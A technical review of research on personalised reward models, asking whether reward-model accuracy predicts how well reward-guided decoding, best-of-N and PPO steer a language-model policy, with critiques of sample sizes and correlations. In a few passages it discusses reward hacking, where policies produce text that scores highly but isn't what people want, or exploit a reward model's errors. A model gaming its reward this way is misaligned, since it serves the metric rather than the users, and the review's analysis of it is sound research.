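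Some loss of accuracy on first halves is unavoidable, because the second half may contain whatever makes a response better or worse. But Nikulkov also trained models whose partial scores had to stay close to the next score and to the final one. This makes a partial score approximate the average final score of the possible completions. For the largest model, accuracy on first halves rose from 60.1 to 88.9 percent, with no loss on finished responses. For the smallest, it rose only from 48.0 to 63.5 percent. Rezk and colleagues used even smaller reward models, with about 135 million parameters on TL;DR and 500 million on the other two datasets.

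*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more favourable results. On 50 prompts, one reward model's score for the first block of a response had a Kendall's tau of 0.42 with its score for the whole response, rising to 0.84 by the third block. The model's scores could be this consistent and still not match what people prefer. If some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response, that alone would also produce a correlation. Decoding is a harder test because the model must compare different continuations of the same text.

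One remedy is to finish the response after each candidate token and score the result, but this is slow. *GenARM* (2024) instead trains a reward model to score the next token directly. Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry loss but also apply it to the openings of the responses in each pair, treating the opening of the preferred response as preferred. Their method produced better text than earlier forms of reward-guided decoding and roughly matched policies trained with reinforcement learning.

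Rezk and colleagues also tested GenARM and found a similar gap between accuracy and results. They infer that the problem is not only in how single tokens are scored. The evidence from TL;DR is weak because their GenARM model was only 53.7 percent accurate there, so it could provide little information about preferences.

### Measuring policy accuracy

To compute policy accuracy, Rezk and colleagues add up this decoding score over every token of an existing response:

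$$s_u(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,r_u(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $r_u$ is the reward model for person $u$. A pair counts as correct when the preferred response has the higher total. Ordinary reward-model accuracy usually depends only on the score for the finished text, but for a 100-token response that score is one of 100 rewards in the sum. A reward model that scores finished responses well but gives meaningless scores to partial ones can therefore have high reward-model accuracy and poor policy accuracy.

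The total log-probability also depends on length. Suppose a 40-token summary averages −1.0 per token and a 60-token summary averages −0.9. The longer summary has the better average, but the totals are −40 and −54, so the shorter one has the higher total. The unguided policy's formula divides by length and the guided policy's doesn't, so a difference between the two policies may not come from the reward model.

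Adding a constant to every reward also changes policy accuracy. It doesn't change reward-model accuracy or the text that the policy writes, because every candidate token gains the same amount. If both summaries have rewards of zero and $\lambda=1$, adding 1 to every reward raises the totals to 0 and 6, so the longer summary now scores higher. The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine this constant, so policy accuracy can partly depend on an arbitrary result of training that has no effect on users.

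### Results on TL;DR and PRISM

For TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues trained on about 2,100 choices from each of 10 people and tested on 100 choices from each of 31 new people. For each trained model, they chose the $\lambda$ that gave the highest policy accuracy on other pairs from the training users. The table shows average results for the smallest and largest policies.

| Method on TL;DR | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
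|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | – | – |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Separate networks, second version | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Separate networks for each person | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Global model | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| GenARM (global) | 53.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Global model that averages over tokens | 38.7% | 53.1% | 62.5% |
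| Policy without a reward model | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

PAL had the highest reward-model accuracy, but it can't score a response token by token, so its policy accuracy can't be measured. LoRe beat the global model on both measures, and its policy accuracy was almost as high as its reward-model accuracy.

The separate networks are the best evidence for the paper's argument because they predicted people's choices better than the global model did, but the policies they steered ranked responses little better than chance. A developer who replaced the global model with one of these networks because of its higher reward-model accuracy would have lowered policy accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

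The unguided policy ranks second in both columns, so reward guidance appears to lower accuracy for every method except LoRe. Length may explain part of this. With the smallest policy, GenARM and the averaging global model had nearly identical policy accuracies, 53.06 and 53.05 percent, although they are different kinds of model. This could happen if tuning gave both a weight near zero, leaving only the policy's own total. The same policy scored 62.0 percent when its total was divided by length, so if this explanation is right, dividing by length raised accuracy by nine points.

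The ranking was different on PRISM, where Rezk and colleagues trained on data from 1,232 people, with about 22 choices each, and tested on 139 new people. Computing policy accuracy took a lot of compute, so they used only one test pair per person for the main results. An appendix gives reward-model accuracy on the full test set.

| Method on PRISM | Reward-model accuracy, one pair each | Reward-model accuracy, full test set | Policy accuracy, 0.5B | Policy accuracy, 7B |
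|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% | – | – |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| LoRe, alternating updates | 67.2% | 60.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Global model that averages over tokens | 62.1% | 59.2% | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| Separate networks, second version | 60.4% | 49.1% | 57.6% | 56.4% |
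| Separate networks for each person | 52.8% | 49.7% | 59.5% | 58.0% |

No personalised model matched the global model's reward-model accuracy, which fits the failed attempts to replicate LoRe's results on this dataset. Rezk and colleagues emphasise that VPL nevertheless had the highest policy accuracy and call this a "complete ranking inversion". Their appendix doesn't support so strong a phrase. VPL led the global model by 1.9 points (fewer than three of the 139 pairs) with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and by 1.2 points with the 1.5-billion one, but trailed it with the two larger policies.

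The global model's policy accuracy is the same, 64.51 percent, at all four policy sizes. The most likely reason is that the tuning gave the reward so much weight that the policy's own probabilities no longer mattered. In that case, this accuracy measures how well the sum of the partial rewards ranks responses and contains almost no information about the policy.

### Why the global model reached 77.9 percent

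The reward model was 77.9 percent accurate on the reduced PRISM test of 139 pairs, but only 64.5 percent accurate on the full test set. The lower figure is in line with other studies, which have found about 60 to 64 percent for an ordinary global model. All nine methods scored lower on the full set, by 3 to 13 points.

Chance alone probably does not explain the global model's drop. If its true accuracy were 64.5 percent, its measured accuracy on a random sample of 139 pairs would have a standard error of about 4 points, but it scored more than three standard errors higher on the reduced test. The pairs in that test were probably easier than average. Ratings in PRISM's opening turns are further apart than those in later turns, so a test that took each person's first pair would contain easier pairs.

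The global model stays ahead on the reduced test set, as Rezk and colleagues point out. But the reduced set affects the correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy, because it ranks the methods more noisily, and noise tends to weaken a correlation.

### Eight methods in each correlation

Rezk and colleagues report a Kendall's tau between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy of 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09 for the three policy sizes on TL;DR, and between 0.17 and 0.29 for the four sizes on PRISM. They conclude that reward-model accuracy can't reliably predict policy accuracy.

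The researchers don't state how many points they used for each correlation. Eight methods have both scores on each dataset, which makes 28 pairs. With one point per method and no ties, tau could only take values spaced 1/14 apart, such as 0.07, 0.14 and 0.29. The TL;DR figures don't fit that spacing, so they must come from something else. The averages and spreads on PRISM are consistent with three training runs per method, so the researchers probably treated each run as a point, which would give 24 points.

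Three runs of the same method are not three independent pieces of evidence about whether accurate methods make good guides. The number that matters is closer to eight. If two orderings of $n$ methods are unrelated, the standard error of tau is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.29 for eight methods. Treating 24 runs as independent would halve it to 0.15 and make the result look much more certain than it is.

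With eight methods, tau must reach 0.64 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy were unrelated, about one experiment in five would give a tau of 0.29 or more. If the true tau were 0.5, which would make reward-model accuracy a useful but imperfect guide, about one in five would give 0.29 or less, assuming the two accuracies follow a joint normal distribution. The published figures are therefore compatible with both no link and a true tau of 0.5. Testing thirty methods would reduce the standard error to 0.13.

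Recalculating tau from the methods' average scores shows how unstable it is.

| Dataset and reward-model accuracy used | Tau, smallest policy | Tau, largest policy |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| PRISM, one pair each | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, full test set | 0.21 | 0.50 |

On TL;DR, removing one method, LoRe, lowers tau for the largest policy from −0.14 to −0.52. On PRISM, the more reliable accuracies give a stronger correlation, up to 0.50, but policy accuracy still comes from only 139 pairs and has a standard error of about 4 points for each method. The differences between policy sizes are not evidence of a trend, because every size uses the same reward models and the same people. The seven published correlations therefore amount to little more than two experiments.

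Even when tau is low, a developer who picked the method with the highest reward-model accuracy would have chosen the best or nearly the best method each time. On TL;DR, LoRe had the highest reward-model accuracy among the methods that can guide decoding, and its policy accuracy was at least 16 points above every other method's. On PRISM, the global reward model was the most accurate, and it ranked first in policy accuracy for two policy sizes and a close second for the other two. Reward-model accuracy was a much worse guide to the order of the remaining methods.

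Reward accuracy and the quality of personalised text do sometimes improve together. *P-Check* (Seo, 2026) describes a personalised reward model based on checklists that improved both, though a result from one method can't establish a general relationship. Ma and colleagues also report a closer link between reward accuracy and policy performance under best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

All of these correlations compare methods, using accuracies averaged over people. They don't show whether a given reward model also guides the policy better for the people whose choices it predicts well. Answering that would require reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy for each person, but PRISM has only one test pair per person, so every individual score is either 0 or 100 percent.

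### Comparing generated titles with real ones

Policy accuracy still concerns responses that the policy did not write. To test what a steered policy writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and paper titles. They have the policy write a title for an abstract, then compare it with the real one. They trained the reward models on 485 researchers and tested them on 126 others, with about 49 pairs per researcher.

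In each pair, the preferred title is the author's own and the rejected one is the real title of a paper with a similar abstract. Rezk and colleagues first tried rejected titles written by a language model, but simple classifiers could recognise these without learning any preferences. Using only human titles avoids this problem, but a reward model can still often identify the right title without any knowledge of the author's taste, by checking which one fits the abstract. This would explain why the global model reached 85 percent and no personalised model beat it.

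The main measure of the generated titles is ROUGE-1, which counts the words two texts share. Suppose the real title is "Learning to Rank with Noisy Labels". "Learning with Noisy Labels" would score 80 out of 100, although it omits ranking. "Robust Ordering from Unreliable Annotations" has nearly the right meaning but would score 0. Measures of this kind remain common in research on personalised writing, and *PrefReward* (2026) uses them to judge product reviews. Rezk and colleagues also used BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meanings, and the methods compared in much the same way.

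The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter policy. The last column shows how often each reward model gave a higher score to the text it had guided than to the unguided policy's text.

| Method on Pref-LaMP | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Wins by its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| LoRe, alternating updates | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
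| Global model that averages over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| GenARM (global) | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| Separate networks, second version | 67.3% | 64.0% | 45.9 | 69.9% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| Separate networks for each person | 65.3% | 64.8% | 45.6 | 61.5% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| Unguided policy | – | – | 45.5 | – |
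| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 47.4 | – |
| Similar examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 | – |

The global model and LoRe differ by 19 points in reward-model accuracy but only 0.01 in ROUGE-1. At every policy size, GenARM scored its own text higher than the unguided text at least 99.8 percent of the time, but at the three larger sizes its text was slightly less like the real titles. Rezk and colleagues call this reward hacking, where the policy produces text that scores high but isn't what people want.

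They criticise earlier work on reward-guided decoding for using the same reward model to steer the policy and to judge the result. This applies to the 19.56 percent rise in average reward that Khanov and colleagues reported. But Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the texts, and it rated theirs as good or better in 64.33 percent of comparisons. That evaluation doesn't depend on the reward model, though counting ties makes the result look more favourable.

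The ROUGE scores may also be nearly identical because the reward models hardly changed the text. Three reward models with very different accuracies scored 45.96, 45.97 and 45.92 with this policy, and the scores were just as close at the other sizes. It is more likely that the models had little effect than that they strongly influenced the text in different ways and still scored so similarly. For this dataset, Rezk and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to balance ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy, and two of those three favour staying close to what the policy would write anyway.

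The poor result for the alternating version of LoRe supports this reading. It averaged 41.1 across three runs, with a spread of 8.4. Two runs scoring about 45.9, like the other methods, and one failed run scoring about 31 would produce these figures. The same calculation gives two runs within 0.04 of the global model's average at every policy size. The claim that this accurate model writes worse titles therefore seems to depend on one bad run in three.

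If the reward models barely affected the text, the global model's 99.9 percent win rate also needs explaining. The two ways of generating text may have differed consistently in format or length, and this difference may have affected the reward model's scores. Running the guided procedure with $\lambda$ set to zero would separate the effect of the procedure from that of the reward.

Rezk and colleagues also correlate ROUGE-1 with reward-model accuracy, policy accuracy and win rate. Kendall's tau is between −0.19 and −0.02 in every case, and they suggest that the negative values indicate reward hacking. However, every value is within one standard error of zero, since the standard error is about 0.27 for nine methods (the number with all the scores) if there is no association.

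Policy accuracy is a poor way to choose a reward model here. The global model that averages over tokens had the highest policy accuracy of any reward model at every size, but its titles scored 7 to 13 points below the ordinary global model's. Choosing the ordinary global model for its reward-model accuracy would have given a ROUGE-1 score within 0.03 of the best reward-guided result at every size.

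### Putting examples in the prompt

The simplest method in the study uses no reward model. It puts eight of the author's past pairs in the policy's prompt, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new abstract. With policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, similar examples gave lower ROUGE-1 scores than the best reward-guided methods. Their scores were 1.7 points higher than those methods with 3 billion parameters and 2.9 points higher with 7 billion. The advantage grew with more than eight examples. Rezk and colleagues recommend this method to developers whose policies have at least 3 billion parameters.

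That is reasonable advice for this task, but the comparison favours the larger policies. Every reward model had 0.5 billion parameters, even when it guided a policy 14 times as large, whereas the prompt method used the larger policy's full ability to read the examples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model might have guided that policy better.

Pref-LaMP also suits the prompt method unusually well because the examples contain titles the author wrote, so the policy can copy the author's vocabulary, punctuation or use of colons. In PRISM, people chose between answers that language models had written, so their past choices contain much less of their own style. Barreto and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 couldn't predict simulated annotators' preferences from ten choices in the prompt.

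It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the examples being the author's own. Titles for similar abstracts show the policy what a title in that field looks like, whoever wrote them. Replacing them with other authors' titles for equally similar abstracts would show how much this matters. In the news-sorting experiment by Romanova and colleagues, matched examples from other people came within a point of the person's own, which suggests that the effect could be small.

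## What reward-model accuracy predicts under best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning normally use a reward model to score only finished responses, so they avoid the unreliable scores for half-written text that affect reward-guided decoding. Accuracy might therefore predict their results better. Ma and colleagues tested this with the six scalar reward models they had run on Personalized RewardBench. They used each reward model to steer the same small policy, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the benchmark's questions. One test used best-of-16, and the other used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. After PPO training, the policy wrote one response per question.

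A larger Qwen model then judged how well each response met the criteria of the person who asked the question. The table gives its scores out of 100. The accuracies are simple averages across the benchmark's three subject areas, so they differ slightly from the pooled figures given earlier.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 18.7 | 14.2 |
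| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 21.9 | 32.9 |
| No reward model | – | 13.6 | 13.6 |

Spearman's rho between accuracy on Ma and colleagues' own benchmark and these scores is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. When they ranked the same reward models by accuracy on the Chatbot Arena and PRISM parts of PersonalRewardBench instead, rho was between 0.03 and 0.14. They conclude that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

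### Six points on a graph

A rho of 0.37 would be weak support for that claim even if it were exact, and six models are too few to estimate it precisely. If accuracy were unrelated to the results, rho would still be 0.26 or more a third of the time by chance, and 0.37 or more a quarter of the time. With six models, rho must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

The smallest InternLM2 model has a large effect on the result. Its accuracy is the lowest by more than 11 points, but it produced the second-best scores in both tests. Without it, rho would rise to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. The averaging method also affects the result. Weighting each pair equally, instead of each subject area, swaps the ranks of the two smaller Skywork models and lowers rho to 0.20 and 0.26.

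Ma and colleagues respond to the concern about sample size by reporting a 95 percent confidence interval for each model's accuracy. Each interval is based on 767 to 1,074 pairs and extends about 3 percentage points either way. The intervals show how precisely we know each model's accuracy. Testing more pairs would narrow them, but would still leave only six models for judging whether accuracy predicts results for reward models in general.

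The intervals also leave the ranking uncertain, since those of the five more accurate models all overlap in two of the three subject areas. The four models in the middle of the table are within 2.6 points of one another, and reordering only those four could put rho anywhere between −0.14 and 0.43. That range includes every correlation reported for the three datasets.

The most accurate model produced the best policy in both tests, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have chosen well. The benchmark therefore scores better on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. But two unrelated rankings of six models would put the same model first one time in six by chance.

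The comparison with Chatbot Arena and PRISM also favours the new benchmark, and some of its advantage may come from its overlap with the downstream test. The policies answered the benchmark's own questions, and the judge used the same criteria that had determined the right response in each benchmark pair. Chatbot Arena and PRISM contain different prompts and record which responses people chose.

Ma and colleagues defend the judge by showing that it agreed with human raters on 97.5 percent of the benchmark's pairs. But those raters also used the criteria, and one response in each pair was deliberately written to avoid them. Sixteen responses from one small model are much harder to tell apart than such a pair. The judge gave the benchmark's rejected responses an average of 39 out of 100, which is higher than any policy's score in the table. The reward models' accuracy was therefore measured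 on much better text than they had to score when steering this policy.

The PPO scores are also erratic. Seven of the 18 scores for individual subject areas are below the untrained policy's. The policy trained with the largest Skywork model scored 36 on lifestyle questions and 2 on society and culture. Ma and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting policy to zero, so nothing limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes. They list only one score per model and subject area, and repeated training runs might well produce a different order.

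### From pairs to the best of several

Best-of-N is harder than choosing between two responses because the right response has to beat all the others. In Zhou and Li's tests on RMGAP, the reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked 69.97 percent of pairs correctly, but it put the right response above all three alternatives only 49.16 percent of the time. No model they tested put the right response first more than 49.27 percent of the time.

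The three comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the right response's score. If that score is unusually high, the response is likely to win all three. If the comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 69.97 percent would imply a success rate of 0.6997³, or 34 percent. A model that guesses at random puts the right response first a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth that independence would imply. One model in the study had a pairwise accuracy of 50.01 percent and a best-of-four accuracy of 25.15 percent.

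A better approximation assumes that each response's score has an independent, normally distributed error and that the right response scores higher on average by a fixed amount. If that amount is large enough for the right response to win 70 percent of pairs, it wins 47 percent of four-way contests, close to the observed 49. In Zhou and Li's data, best-of-four accuracy is roughly what pairwise accuracy implies, and the leading models rank in almost the same order on both measures, although Zhou and Li say that high pairwise accuracy does not necessarily translate into effective selection.

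With one right response among 16, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 19 percent, compared with 6 percent for guessing. A real user would probably lose less than this suggests, because several of the 16 responses may suit them about equally well. Zhou and Li leave training a policy with the reward models to future work.

### Reward models for general quality

The link between accuracy and results is also uneven when personal preferences play little part. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a policy with 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results, at 0.87 on Pearson's measure, which compares the scores themselves and not just their order. These reward models varied widely in quality, whereas five of the six in Ma and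 colleagues' experiment have accuracies within 5 points of one another. A narrow range tends to lower a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same.

With PPO, by contrast, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar policies, although low-scoring ones led to worse policies. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Policies from reward models in that range scored close to the 60.3 of a policy trained directly on the same preference data.

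Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies when the reward model and the policy descended from different models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. None of Ma and colleagues' six reward models came from the same family as their Qwen policy, which may partly explain their erratic PPO scores.

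Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled experiment. They made ten reward models from one Llama model by randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, and measured what share of the possible improvement in the true score optimising for each substitute achieved. If optimising for the true standard raises the true score by 2 points and optimising for the substitute raises it by 1.5, that share is 75 percent.

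Spearman's rho between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's tau was 0.66 and 0.47, higher than the 0.08 to 0.31 that Rezk and colleagues found for reward-guided decoding. But substitutes with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The 90 pairings all come from ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent pairings would be. Randomly reversed labels resemble annotators' mistakes more than differences in taste, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reward model is consistently wrong about one group.

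The correlation depended somewhat on how researchers measured accuracy. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised rho from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Rewriting the test prompts, so that they no longer matched the prompts the policy would answer, weakened the correlation for PPO. A person's future requests will usually differ from the prompts in a benchmark, so benchmark accuracy could also be a weaker predictor for personalised models.

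Later reinforcement learning experiments found weaker correlations between reward-model accuracy and policy improvement. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. Spearman's rho between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 models, significance requires a rho of about 0.56. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after training.

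The link between reward-model accuracy and downstream performance can also be weak outside personal preferences. Accuracy is a good guide to best-of-N performance when the candidate reward models range from poor to excellent. It is a much worse guide to reinforcement learning performance when all the candidates are reasonably good, as they are for most developers.

### Accurate models that teach slowly

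Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* why reinforcement learning can give poor results with an accurate reward model. In best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters, no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average for that prompt and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, training hardly changes the policy, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

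Suppose a policy produces each of two responses half the time. One reward model gives them rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, but the second model's training signal is 50 times weaker.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for the true reward to rise by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the reward over responses from the starting policy, averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can succeed by giving one good response a much higher reward than everything else. Because $V$ depends on what the policy tends to write, the same reward model can be a good teacher for one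 policy and a bad one for another.

In their main experiment, the researchers used an existing reward model to represent the true preferences. They trained five reward models that were 59 to 66 percent accurate on the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together while keeping their order, so it was 100 percent accurate. With all the models on the same scale, the sixth had a variance of 0.11, while the other five had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones.

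One of the imperfect reward models did better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26, for the first couple of passes through the training prompts. With longer training, improvement under the imperfect models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training continues.

After the first pass, the rank correlation with improvement was 0.71 for variance and −0.54 for accuracy on existing responses. Like Ma and colleagues' correlations, these come from six reward models, and the researchers built one of the six to be accurate but slow, so the direct comparison and the proof are better evidence.

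Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score can speed up training. In their example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy is much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one, training first pushes it towards the mediocre response, where it can stall for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues also designed a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

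Neither paper covers annotators with different tastes, but the same mechanism matters for them. In the noisy 80/20 example, the global model predicts that 74 percent of annotators will choose the larger group's preferred response on a disputed pair, which gives that response a lead of 1.05 points. A model personalised to a member of the larger group predicts a 90 percent chance that this person will choose it, which gives a lead of 2.20 points. Both models are 90 percent accurate for this person, the highest possible.

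Suppose a policy initially writes the two responses equally often, and the penalty for changing the policy has weight $\beta = 1$. Ideal training with the global model would lead it to write this person's preferred response 74 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the personalised model. For someone in the smaller group, the figures would be 26 percent with the global model and 90 percent with the personalised one.

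Personalisation could therefore improve the answers of people whose choices the global model already predicts as well as any model could, and comparing accuracies would not show this gain. Best-of-N with the same two responses would give the person in the larger group the same answer under both models. Lowering $\beta$ would not solve the global model's problem, because it would also exaggerate the differences on pairs where everyone agrees.

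### Testing the link person by person

All the correlations above, like Rezk and colleagues' results, are across reward models rather than people. Work from 2026 only partly tests whether the link holds for each person.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* compares a personalised ranker with four general reward models on nine datasets of personal writing. On every dataset, when choosing from 64 responses, the personalised ranker picked text closer to what the person had written than any general model did. It beat the best general model by 0.010 to 0.048 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The best general model achieved at most 23 percent of the improvement that would come from always picking the closest response.

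The ranker was much less useful when it guided a single response as the policy wrote it. On seven of the nine datasets, the guided response scored between one unguided response and the best of four. So a reward model with a given accuracy can help a lot or a little, depending on how developers use it. However, these scores are averages for each dataset, and a response that resembles someone's own writing isn't necessarily the one they would prefer to receive.

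Zhang and colleagues used their personalised reward model, P-GenRM, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Three other language models rated how well the policy's responses suited each person, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is a useful check on one reward model, but testing whether accuracy predicts the outcome requires several reward models of different accuracy. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that personalised reward models better matched the known preferences of groups of workers, but leaves tests of generated text to future work.

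*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) has the kind of data needed for a person-by-person test. It trains a global reward model and separate models for the 20 or 30 people with the most data, using up to 3,000 or 5,000 samples from each person and holding out a fifth for validation. Most datasets have far fewer samples per person. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points and has a correlation of 0.6 with how well the policy serves them. With 22 pairs per person, the median in PRISM after filtering, the error in each person's measured accuracy would be about 10 points, and the measured correlation would be only 0.27. With 600 held-out choices per person, it would be 0.56.
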